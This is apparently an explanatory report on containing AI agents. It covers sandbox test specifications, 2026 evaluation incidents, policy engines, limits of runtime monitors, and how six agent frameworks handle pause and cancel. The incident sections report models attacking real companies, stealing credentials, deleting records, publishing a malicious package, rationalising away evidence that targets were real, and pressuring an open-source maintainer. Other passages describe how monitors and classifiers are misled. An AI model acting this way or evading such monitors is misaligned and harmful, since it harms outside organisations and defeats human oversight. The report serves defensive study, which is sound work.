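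The shop can apply some of these layers to an agent that is already running. Engineers can shorten the allowlist or revoke a key in the middle of a run, and can reverse either step just as easily. Moving an agent from a container to a virtual machine usually requires stopping and restarting it. A company that might want the stronger layers in an emergency therefore has to build them beforehand.

### Writing a sandbox as a list of tests

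A useful sandbox specification lists claims that can each be checked as true or false, because a claim like "runs in a secure sandbox" is too vague to test. The shop's coding agent, for example, might have one writable folder, no stored secrets and access to only two addresses. These are the model's interface and a package mirror, which is the shop's own copy of the public packages its program uses.

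| Line of the specification | What must work | What must fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can write only to the project folder | Creating and deleting a file in that folder | Creating a file in the home folder, the system folders or any folder shared from the host |
| The agent can reach only the model's interface and the package mirror | Getting a valid reply from each | Connecting to a test server that the shop runs on the public internet |
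| The sandbox holds no stored secrets | Getting an answer from the model through the proxy | Finding a key in any file, setting or running program that the agent can read |

Each line needs tests of both permitted and forbidden connections. If the script tried only forbidden connections, a sandbox with a broken network card would pass. The forbidden target has to be a server that is definitely running, because otherwise the connection could fail even if the sandbox didn't block it. The shop can confirm that the server is running by contacting it from an ordinary computer at the same moment. The server's log provides a second check, since it should show only the visit from the ordinary computer.

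The third line is the hardest to confirm because a search finds only the kinds of secrets it is written to detect. The shop can test the search by hiding a dummy key in a copy of the sandbox and checking whether the script finds it.

This specification also limits only where the agent can connect, not what it can do there. A public package registry accepts uploads as well as downloads, so an agent that can reach one may be able to publish software publicly. The shop should make its mirror read-only and add a fourth line to the specification, with a test upload that must fail.

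### The evaluations that had internet access

Cybersecurity tests need good sandboxes more than most work does, because the developer asks the model to break into things. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from another machine on the network. Anthropic ran some of these challenges in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Its prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and neither firm knew, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

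Anthropic discovered its own incidents only because OpenAI disclosed a more serious one. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped their sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and breached Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations and began reviewing its transcripts. By the next day it had identified three incidents, in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. On July 27 it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organizations whose systems its models had entered. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

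Anthropic judged the first incident the most serious in its impact. The fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this match to a human oversight. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company and attacked it. The model extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data.

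In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. PyPI's automatic defenses removed the package, so the first intervention that worked came from a third party outside the test. A read-only mirror, like the one in the shop's specification, would have blocked the upload.

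The third incident involved an unreleased research model, which scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the target was real and stopped. This is only weak evidence that a good model can make up for a bad sandbox, because when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases.

That result comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September. The report also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used AI agents to search the transcripts in July but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed those runs in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organization. Anthropic then searched about 481 million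 transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. METR has since agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff as well as transcripts, and its findings should be better evidence than the company's own search.

The September assessment also changed the explanation. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models' written reasoning described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic now regrets relying so heavily on that reasoning. It found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account had not mentioned.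 Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both explanations can be right, because a sandbox is meant to limit the harm when a model behaves badly.

Meta and Google had similar cases. On August 5, Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness in another company's systems during a test. Its spokesperson, quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also classes this case and Anthropic's as configuration errors, unlike OpenAI's breach. The Information reported that the model had also altered the company's internal environment, but Meta has not confirmed this, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment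 configuration and evidence* (2026). Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran, according to a press report that Willison quotes.

Irregular has acknowledged that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few interactions with its environments. CyberScoop reports that the models in Irregular's tests included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same supplier was therefore involved in incidents at four competing developers. Using a specialist probably made sense for each of them, but sharing one meant that a single kind of mistake could affect them all.

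### What Anthropic added

Anthropic conceded a month later that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the environment. Before resuming external tests, it asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to new practices, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under these practices, by default, the sandbox has no internet access and can connect only to the model's own interface. Keys are kept outside the sandbox, and evaluators verify the configuration before every evaluation.

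Evaluators should also have the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox before the real test. They should do this under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. This exercise might find an unknown flaw of the kind OpenAI's models exploited, which a connection test can't do.

Another new check is to confirm that the challenge can be solved. In two of the July incidents, the model looked elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target. In the January incident, the model attacked outsiders after it could not abort its task. This suggests that a sandbox specification should also require a working way for the agent to give up, which Anthropic's list does not include.

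Prompts now have to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the model has no internet access. A false claim gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise, whereas an instruction still applies if the sandbox fails. But an instruction is only a request, and Opus 4.7 had attacked a company even though it recognized in its reasoning that the company was real.

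Finally, a monitor has to watch each run live and end it if the model goes out of scope. The earlier incidents left plenty of time for this, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviors from the incidents. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Network traffic is less likely to mislead a monitor than the model's reasoning is, so a monitor should probably treat any connection to an unlisted address as a violation, whatever explanation the model gives.

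### Why the check has to come from inside

Anthropic and Irregular each had reason to think the machines were sealed. What an agent can reach depends on all the layers together, including the supplier's network, but a settings file records only what an engineer intended for one layer. An engineer who reads the settings may miss a route that isn't listed there. A script that runs inside the sandbox, with the agent's account and connection, tests all the layers together.

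Reviewing transcripts afterward is a poor substitute for testing the connection beforehand. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. With six bad runs in 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of them. The connection was open whether or not the model misused it, so a single attempt to reach an outside server could have revealed the problem before any model started work.

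The checks should come before each run because engineers change sandboxes. They update the software, edit a firewall rule, or open a connection for one job and forget to close it. If any check fails, the run shouldn't start. On a run that lasts a day or more, repeating the checks periodically would also catch later changes. Irregular was not the only firm with misconfigured sandboxes. When Anthropic scanned recent tests in its own, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

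An ordinary script is better suited to this than the model, because a script that reaches the shop's own test server doesn't need to interpret anything. The research model in the third incident spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet.

### What the cybersecurity agencies ask for

Government agencies had recommended much of this before the incidents came to light. In May 2026, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including ASD's ACSC, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend that organizations separate high-risk agents from one another, so that one agent's failure doesn't spread, and replace long-lived keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also say agents should have no write access to logs, because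 an agent that can edit its own record can spoil an investigation. In uncertain situations, agents should by default stop and refer the matter to a person.

ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an approval may remain in force after circumstances change. More broadly, they recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many businesses already use agents for more than that, so the advice on isolation is likely to be more useful to them.

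The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20, after the incidents, and plans to replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants agents always to run in a sandbox, with network access denied by default where possible and proxies that supply credentials without revealing them. The advice defines four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no external network, with the model running locally. A similar scale for computing ranges from no isolation to dedicated hardware.

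The shop's coding agent would fall between the two ends of the network scale, which seems about right for software repair. The highest level of isolation would require running a model on the shop's own machines, and that model would probably be less capable. This drawback is easier to justify for a test that asks a model to carry out attacks.

According to Turner, the NCSC asks organizations to validate their configurations regularly, which is looser than Anthropic's rule of checking before every evaluation. But the NCSC goes further in other ways, suggesting that organizations run early experiments during office hours, when people can step in, and make an agent's traffic easy for outsiders to trace to its owner. Traceable traffic would have helped the companies in the Anthropic incidents if they had noticed the intrusions. The NCSC also wants operators to be able to halt an agent immediately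 by cutting its network access and its link to the model, as well as by stopping the program.

A sandbox can pass every test and still allow harm if its specification permits too much. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents open internet access in a cyber test. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports that some of them, mostly running on Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer spotted the attempt, and it failed. When an agent needs the internet and an allowlist would be too restrictive, the NCSC suggests a proxy that holds any communication outside the agreed boundaries until a person approves it.

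## Restricting an agent's actions: permissions, rate limits and interruptions

Even in a sandbox, the refund agent needs a connection to the payment service, and it can send wrong refunds through that connection. Restriction therefore applies to the agent's actions. The simplest form is a permission check that allows or denies each request.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Krti Tallam argues that agents need more than these two answers. An ordinary permission check evaluates a single request from a single user and keeps no record of earlier ones. It may therefore allow an agent to read a confidential file and then e-mail a stranger, because each step is harmless on its own. Tallam proposes a policy engine, a program that tracks the agent throughout its run and can respond in six ways: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll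 back.

### Six responses to one refund

Every intervention uses the run's current state as an input. Rolling back returns the run to an earlier checkpoint and compensates for the actions the run has taken since then.

| Response | Further input | Output | What the software must support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A condition and, optionally, a time limit | A suspended run, with a token for resuming it | Saving the run at that point and restarting it from there |
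| Escalate | The context, and the person or system that will decide | A pending request, with the run waiting for the answer | A queue that records requests, notifies the decider and acts on the answer |
| Narrow | The permissions to remove | A run that continues with fewer permissions | Permissions that can change mid-run, in every system that checks them |
| Modify | The proposed action and a rule for rewriting it | A run that continues with the rewritten action | Swapping one action for another before it takes effect |
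| Defer | A condition and a deadline | A waiting run that restarts once the condition holds | A program that watches for the condition and wakes the run |

Suppose the shop limits its agent to refunds of $200, and the agent proposes a $900 refund. A pause would hold the payment until, for example, the engine had rechecked the agent's permissions. If the shop has set a time limit on the pause and nobody responds before it expires, the agent carries on. A later check might still stop the payment, but a shop that wants the payment blocked when nobody responds shouldn't set a time limit.

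If the engine defers the refund instead, it waits until the warehouse scans the returned camera. If the deadline passes before the scan, the engine makes a new decision, often to pause or escalate.

Escalating is probably the best response here, because the shop may well owe the $900. The clerk who receives the request can answer with any of the six responses, so she could approve the refund on condition that the camera arrives. Tallam would attach the approval rule to the permission to give out money, whichever tool the agent uses. A rule that named only the refund tool would not stop the agent from issuing $900 in store credit without approval.

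This doesn't by itself stop an agent from splitting a large refund into pieces too small to need approval, although Tallam claims it does. If every use of the permission triggers escalation, a clerk has to approve even $20 refunds. If only amounts over $200 trigger it, five refunds of $180 go through. The engine also needs a running total of refunds for each customer, which it could keep in its session record, and the total has to carry over from one run to the next.

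Modifying the action would change the payment from $900 to $200 and send it. The agent receives the altered version as if it had proposed it, so it might mark the order as settled and leave the customer $700 short. Modification is better suited to details that don't affect the agent's task, such as a customer's identity number, which can be replaced with a stand-in code.

Narrowing the agent's permissions could stop it from moving money for the rest of the run. The refund would fail, but the agent could still answer complaints. Narrowing is also useful before anything goes wrong. For example, an agent that has just read a confidential file can lose its permission to send messages outside the company.

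### Where the engine can intervene

Tallam divides an agent's work into seven points at which the engine can step in:

1. **Plan formation:** the agent decides to read the complaint, check the order and issue a refund.
2. **Context retrieval:** it fetches the complaint and the order.
3. **Tool selection:** it chooses the refund tool.
4. **Argument generation:** it fills in the customer's name and the $900.
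5. **Action commit:** the request leaves for the payment provider.
6. **Output return:** the provider's reply comes back.
7. **Audit emission:** the engine seals its record of what happened.

The engine can't apply a limit on amounts until argument generation, unless the plan already includes the refund amount. Action commit is the last point at which the engine can block the refund without having to compensate for it. Action commit may come slightly before the actual commit point, because some providers can cancel a payment they have accepted but not yet sent.

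Tallam considers plan formation the most valuable point, because the engine can evaluate the whole sequence of steps before any of them happens. Few agent frameworks let outside software intervene there. Access to the next three points varies, and only action commit is available in all of them. At that point the engine has the least information about the reason for the payment. If the engine can intervene only at action commit, and can only allow an action or pause it forever, it is equivalent to an ordinary permission check. A shop using a standard framework might start with little more than that, as Tallam's adoption plan for existing systems does.

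### Permissions along a chain of agents

Agents often hand parts of their work to other agents. The shop's manager might authorize the refund agent, which then asks a helper agent to compare photographs of returned goods with the original orders. Many systems check only the permissions of whoever makes the final request. This allows what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful program to act for them.

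Tallam's rule is that each party can pass on only permissions it holds. If K₀ is the manager's set of permissions, K₁ the refund agent's and K₂ the helper's, then K₂ must be a subset of K₁, and K₁ a subset of K₀. The engine then allows an action only if it falls within the intersection of all the sets:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

The manager may be able to refund $1,000, the refund agent $200, and the helper nothing, since it only needs to read orders. An attacker who took complete control of the helper could then read orders but couldn't send money. Each party signs the permissions it hands over, so an attacker would have to steal a key to forge a larger set.

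If every set lies inside the one before it, the intersection is the same as the last set, but computing it still matters because permissions expire. Suppose the refund agent receives a permission at 9:00 that lasts an hour, and at 9:50 passes it to another agent, also for an hour. The second agent's copy would last until 10:50, but the intersection removes the permission at 10:00, when the first agent's copy expires.

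The rule makes it harder to restrict a running system, because the engine uses the permissions each party held when it delegated, even if it has since lost them. If the shop takes away the manager's refund rights at noon, an agent she authorized at 11:50 keeps its refund rights until they expire. Stopping the agent sooner presumably means narrowing its permissions directly, along with those of any agents it has authorized. Tallam requires every permission to have an expiry date, so the delay is finite, and short lifetimes keep it small.

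### Rate limits

A common method of throttling is the token bucket. For example, a bucket might hold up to 10 tokens and gain one every 6 seconds. Each refund uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the refund has to wait.

An agent that starts with a full bucket can send 10 refunds at once. Another 10 tokens arrive during the first minute, so the agent can send at most about 20 refunds in that minute, and 10 a minute after that. It can send at most about 10 + t/6 refunds in any period of t seconds. The bucket refills while the agent is idle, so after an idle minute the agent can send another 10 at once.

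Rate limits reduce harms that build up through repetition, such as refunding the same order in a loop, flooding customers with e-mail, or scanning thousands of outside computers, as one of Anthropic's models did. Their main benefit is giving people more time to notice a fault. If someone notices it after five minutes, the agent has sent at most about 60 refunds, whereas an agent without a limit might have sent thousands.

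The limit does little to stop rarer mistakes. The shop's ordinary 1,000 refunds a day, including the 20 wrong ones, would pass through this bucket in under two hours.

A rate limit that counts actions does not stop a single large one. A $50,000 transfer, or a command that deletes the whole order database, uses one token, just as a $5 refund does. The shop can partly fix this by requiring one token per dollar or per record and sizing the bucket to match. It still needs a permission rule for actions that should never happen. All the agents working on the queue also have to share one bucket, because ten agents with a bucket each could send 200 refunds in the first minute.

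### What a monitor can enforce

No monitor can enforce every rule, however well it's built. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that if a monitor can only watch a program's actions and halt it, the rules it enforces must be safety properties. These are rules that a program breaks at a definite moment and can't repair later. "Never refund more than $200" is a safety property, because the monitor can halt the program just before the offending refund. "Every customer who returns an item eventually gets a refund" isn't, because however long a customer has waited, the refund could still come.

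Basin et al. (2012) summarize the conditions behind this result. The sequence of actions must be enough to show whether the program has followed the rule, and a run that follows the rule overall must never have broken it along the way. The monitor must also be able to stop every relevant action. This is often unrealistic, so Basin et al. distinguish actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) extends this distinction to several levels of control. For example, the shop's monitor can block a refund but can't stop time from passing, so it can't enforce a 14-day deadline for paying refunds unless it can send the money itself.

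*Enforceable Security Policies* explains that a monitor also cannot enforce rules about the flow of information, because no single run shows whether a program has broken them. For example, whether a reply to one customer reveals something about another depends on what the agent would have written if the second customer's data had been different, but the monitor sees only what the agent did write. Tallam's ban on outside messages after a confidential read avoids this problem by enforcing a stricter rule, which also blocks messages that would have revealed nothing.

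*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action without halting the program and can insert actions of its own. It can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". To enforce this rule, it holds each payment back, lets the program continue, and releases the payment when the confirmation appears. This assumes that the program can continue before the payment has happened. An agent that needed the provider's transaction number to write the confirmation would get stuck.

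In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) adapts the theory to agents whose actions can't be undone. The monitor becomes a gate that examines each tool call before it takes effect, and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. A good gate never lets a violation through and never interferes with an agent that is following the rules. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce only safety properties, and only those it can check with the memory and facts available to it. It therefore can't enforce the payment rule. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may obstruct an agent that was about to confirm. Being able to replace calls doesn't let the gate enforce any more rules.

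Many useful rules still qualify. A gate can cap each customer's daily refunds by keeping one counter per customer and checking that the day's total plus the new refund stays under the cap. It can also block all messages after a user withdraws permission. The proof assumes that the information the gate uses is correct, that a trusted clock supplies the date, and that blocking an action has no side effects.

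Those assumptions often fail, because rules such as "never e-mail personal information to a stranger" require judgment. The gate then has to rely on a classifier, often a second language model, which will miss some violations and block some harmless actions. Ray shows that the information available to the classifier determines the best possible trade-off between these errors, so combining several classifiers that see the same information can't improve on it. Small error rates also add up over a long run. If a classifier independently misses 1 percent of violations, an agent that attempts 50 of them will get at least one through about 40 percent of the time.

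Setting the classifier's threshold on past examples can guarantee a low average risk, but sometimes only by blocking everything. In Ray's tests with a 5 percent target for missed violations, all 23 classifiers ended up blocking everything. The guarantee also depends on future violations resembling past ones. When Ray added a short misleading text to the material the classifiers read, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven he tested this way.

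Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran a small model through 949 episodes of AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 but blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. A lenient gate blocked 12 percent of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction that could be due to chance.

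In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks, but five others succeeded only with it in place. The lenient gate prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it in place. Ray takes these new attacks as proof that the gate altered the agent's behavior, although some may be due to ordinary variation between runs. Either way, operators can't reliably predict what a gate will do by replaying old logs, and should test it on a working agent.

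### Choosing which rules to enforce at run time

Even an enforceable rule may not be worth enforcing while the agent works. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, recommends doing so only when four conditions hold:

- The software can observe the event before it happens.
- The rule is definite enough for a program to apply.
- The organization can tolerate the interruptions.
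- Reviewing the action afterward would be too late.

Koch applies the four criteria to an agent that buys supplies for a company. A rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 meets all four. But a program can't apply a rule as open-ended as "rank suppliers fairly", so the company has to handle fairness through the design of the ranking, audits and human review. Koch adds that run-time rules are easier to enforce when the agent is given few tools.

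The shop's $200 limit meets the conditions, but requiring approval for every refund would probably fail two of them. A clerk would have to interrupt her work 1,000 times a day, and reviewing a $20 refund the next day is usually soon enough, since the shop can absorb the loss.

Measurement can partly determine how much interruption an organization can tolerate. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) tested a system that pauses an agent before its next action when the agent lacks required information, can't confirm the state of things, or would make a commitment nobody has authorized. The system identifies what is missing, and the pause leads to a question, a single check or a handover to a person. In a preliminary evaluation of 144 scenarios and seven model families, the system blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions. Usability on tasks the agent had authority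 to do was 75 to 92 percent.

If the lower figure carried over to the shop, about 245 of its 980 valid refunds would have problems each day. That might be acceptable for $900 refunds but not for $20 ones. Koch's conditions don't include a cutoff between the two. They are a design aid that Koch illustrates with one example and hasn't tested in a real deployment.

### Whether the six responses are enough

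Tallam claims that the six responses are complete, meaning that no policy for governing agents needs any other response. Tallam argues that, across the seven points, they cover every kind of intervention seen in deployed systems and recent research, but acknowledges that this isn't a formal proof.

The list omits the most common decision, which is to allow an action. Tallam treats it as a trivial case, and this is mostly a matter of naming. Treating a denial as an endless pause is more of a problem, because a paused agent can't tell the customer to telephone the shop, as it could after a refusal. An endless pause is also a poor substitute for a halt, because the run keeps a token that someone could use to resume it.

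Koch lists different decisions: allow, deny, escalate, rewrite and log only. Tallam's list omits logging, but this matters little because Tallam's engine records every decision anyway. Neither list includes throttling, but deferring an action until the token bucket contains a token can reproduce it.

The edit automaton's ability to insert actions is harder to reproduce. Deferring a payment until the agent confirms it wouldn't work, because the agent is waiting and can't write the confirmation. The engine could add a confirmation to the agent's plan, but that wouldn't guarantee that the agent reaches that step.

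Tallam also says that all six responses are available at all seven points, but the paper's table of requirements contradicts this. The table doesn't include deferring at argument generation or rolling back at context retrieval. Once the agent reaches audit emission, the engine can only modify the record or compensate for the action. The six responses are a useful vocabulary, but a company adopting them should at least add "refuse" and "halt".

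### How far the evidence goes

Tallam built the core of the policy engine and tested it with a simulated agent and simulated infrastructure. In 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, the engine computed the correct permissions every time. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator didn't hold. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average for chains of up to 16 links and a policy of 32 clauses. An agent's action usually takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds, so the engine's delay is negligible.

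Tallam tested the engine's logs by deleting one record at random from each. Linking each record to the one before it revealed only 88.2 percent of the deletions, because no record linked back to the last one. Regularly certifying the end of the log raised detection to 100 percent.

These tests show that the code follows its own definitions. They provide little evidence about how well the architecture would protect a real shop, because Tallam has not run the full system on a live agent benchmark such as AgentDojo. The arguments for the architecture's correctness are also based on how its parts fit together, not on formal proof. The speed measurements leave out the slower parts of a real system, such as issuing a new credential, which can take tens of milliseconds, and checking the sensitivity of individual records, which can take seconds.

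The architecture also needs a language for writing its rules, and Tallam says no existing language has all the necessary features. Adding features can make rules harder to check. Ray proves that if a language has two counters that rules can increase, decrease and test for zero, no program can determine for every rule whether it will ever apply. Simple daily caps avoid this problem because their counters only go up.

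Concentrating decisions in one engine also means that an attacker who controlled it would control every decision. The engine checks only whether the agent has the authority to act. The shop's 20 wrong refunds a day average $40, so most are probably within the $200 limit, and the engine would allow them unless another rule required proof that the customer had returned the goods.

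## Pausing, rejecting and cancelling: a test of six agent frameworks

Holding a $900 refund for a clerk only helps if the software running the agent keeps the refund from going out in the meantime. Many developers get that software from an agent framework, a library that runs the model, its tools and its parallel tasks, and has built-in controls for pausing and cancelling. *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint Sajjad Khan published in July 2026, tests these controls in six open-source frameworks. In all six, he found cases where an action still took effect after a person or a program had apparently stopped it.

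### Four guarantees and the commit point

Khan tests whether each framework provides four guarantees:

1. While a run waits for approval, no action that needs approval happens.
2. An action that a person rejects never happens.
3. Resuming a run does not repeat actions it has already taken.
4. Once the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, none of the run's remaining actions takes effect.

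Khan judges all four at the commit point, when the refund tool can no longer withdraw the payment. Other tests would be easier to run but less useful, because a cancelled tool may harmlessly keep calculating without sending any money, and a framework may report that it has cancelled a run while a tool is still about to pay someone. Khan therefore records when each action takes effect and compares that with what the framework reported.

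Some actions have more than one commit point. A shop may reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later, and the customer can see both steps. If a clerk approves the reservation but rejects the collection, the reservation stays in place until someone releases it. Khan advises treating each step as a separate action and requiring approval for the one that nobody can reverse.

### How an action gets past a pause

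The main failure occurs when an agent does two things at once. LangGraph, for example, divides a run into steps. Branches that are ready at the same time run together in one step, and the next step begins only when they have all finished or paused. With the refund agent, the failure would go like this:

1. The agent decides to refund $900 and to e-mail the customer that the money is on its way. It requests both actions together.
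2. The framework starts both, each on its own branch.
3. The refund branch asks for approval and stops.
4. The e-mail branch has no approval request of its own, so it sends the e-mail.
5. The framework returns control to the shop's program, which shows the clerk the request.
6. The clerk rejects the refund, but the customer has already received the e-mail.

The clerk can't prevent this by answering faster, because the e-mail goes out before she sees the request. When Khan varied the length of the pause in LangGraph from zero to two seconds, the parallel action happened in all 20 trials at every length. The guarantee about rejection fails for the same reason, so Khan doesn't count that failure as a separate defect.

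To check that he hadn't just picked awkward examples, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. Each had three to eight tasks, including one approval request and one to three actions with side effects. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request took place during the pause. None of the 331 actions that were scheduled for later steps but didn't depend on the approval did, and neither did any of the 363 that depended on it.

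*How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, a forum thread about a slightly newer release of LangGraph, describes the same boundary. MSJavaScript asked how to pause one branch while the others continued. A respondent tested this and found that a parallel task in the same step as the pause still ran, but the task after it waited until the run resumed.

Khan argues that any framework with parallel branches has three options when an approval request stops only its own branch. It can make the other branches wait, which loses much of the benefit of running them in parallel. Otherwise, it can let their actions through or send every action to a separate component that decides when the action may go ahead. All five frameworks that offer approval before an action let the parallel actions through.

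### Repeated actions on resume

When someone resumes a paused LangGraph run, the paused task starts again from the beginning. If that task issues a $50 credit and then pauses for approval of a larger refund, the customer gets the credit twice. The Python and JavaScript versions both do this.

When a LangGraph workflow resumes, only the paused task starts again. According to LangChain's documentation for LangGraph, when one task in a step fails, the tasks that succeeded don't run again on resume. This matches Khan's results on random workflows, where each action that had finished on another branch happened exactly once.

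None of the other three frameworks he tested for this repeated the action. Microsoft's and OpenAI's save the results of completed work along with the paused run, and LlamaIndex's saves how far the task had got. LangGraph developers can avoid the problem too. The respondent to MSJavaScript suggests putting the action in its own task after the pause, or making it idempotent, which means that repeating the request has no further effect. Many payment services support this by accepting a key with each request and ignoring a second request with the same key.

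Khan also reported a related LangGraph bug. If the program crashed while saving its progress, a completed task could run again on one machine but not on another, even though both crashed at the same point. Several other developers reproduced the duplicated action, and maintainers or community members have proposed three fixes.

### Actions after a cancellation or timeout

Whether a cancellation works can depend on how the developer wrote the tool. An asynchronous Python function hands control back to the framework whenever it waits for something, such as a reply from a server, and the framework can end it there. LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's all cancelled such tools cleanly. An ordinary blocking function runs on a separate thread, which Python has no safe way to kill. The framework may then report that it has cancelled the run even though the payment still goes out a few seconds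 later. In JavaScript, even asynchronous work can't be interrupted from outside.

Timeouts fail in more varied ways. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from outside, and actions still took effect after it expired. OpenAI's framework avoids the problem by not allowing a time limit on a blocking tool. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the overdue work has finished, so no action takes effect after the report, but the limit doesn't prevent the action.

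| Framework | Parallel action during a pause | Repeated action on resume | Action after cancellation | Action after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes for blocking tools, no for asynchronous ones | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes, even for asynchronous tools | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes for blocking tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes for blocking tools, no for asynchronous ones | Yes |
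| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes for blocking tools, no for asynchronous ones | No |
| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | Not tested | Yes | No, but the action lands before the report |

Khan used scripted plans so that a model's randomness couldn't affect the results, and he got the same results in at least three computing environments. He considers the failure during a pause the most serious because it can override a person's decision about an irreversible action. The harm from a repeated action depends on whether the receiving service ignores duplicates. A late action after a cancellation or timeout is usually limited to what the tool was already doing.

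An obvious alternative is a durable-execution engine, which records each completed piece of work so that a long process can survive a crash. Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, a well-known one. It passed the test for repeated actions because it returns the recorded result instead of repeating the work. But a parallel action still happened while the process waited for approval, and actions still took effect after a timeout. Cancellation worked only if the tool regularly signalled that it was alive, because Temporal uses those signals to deliver the order to stop. Khan doesn't count any of this as a broken promise, since Temporal's documentation describes how it handles cancellations and timeouts and never implies that waiting on one branch pauses the others.

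### How often models trigger the failure

The failure during a pause can happen only if the model requests several actions at once. To measure how often models do this, Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool, such as a money transfer, and two harmless lookup tools. He ran each task 100 times per model and counted the runs in which the model called the consequential tool in the same turn as a lookup.

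He then ran four models on three of the tasks most likely to produce this plan, using a real LangGraph workflow. The action happened during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs with the triggering plan, ten tasks | Highest rate on one task | Live runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 75% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 90% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 34% | 26 of 300 |
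| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 17% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 0 of 300 |

These rates depended heavily on how Khan accessed the models. He first used an intermediary service for all five families, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama almost never produced the plan. But through that service they also never combined two harmless lookups in 90 attempts, so their low rates weren't evidence of caution. When he tried other routes, Llama's rate rose from nearly zero to 8 percent. The two highest rates in the table belong to models released in 2024, so they may be a poor guide to newer models.

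The figure of 215 also needs care, because Khan's live workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel branch. Once a model had produced the triggering plan, this layout more or less ensured that the action would happen during the pause, and it did every time. Khan acknowledges that this is close to what the mechanism predicts. The live test therefore mainly measures how often models produce the plan. It doesn't show LangGraph running an action that was placed behind its own approval request.

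The plan he counted would also often be harmless. If the agent looks up an order while that order's refund waits for approval, nobody loses anything. The shop has a problem when the agent combines two consequential actions and only one of them requires approval.

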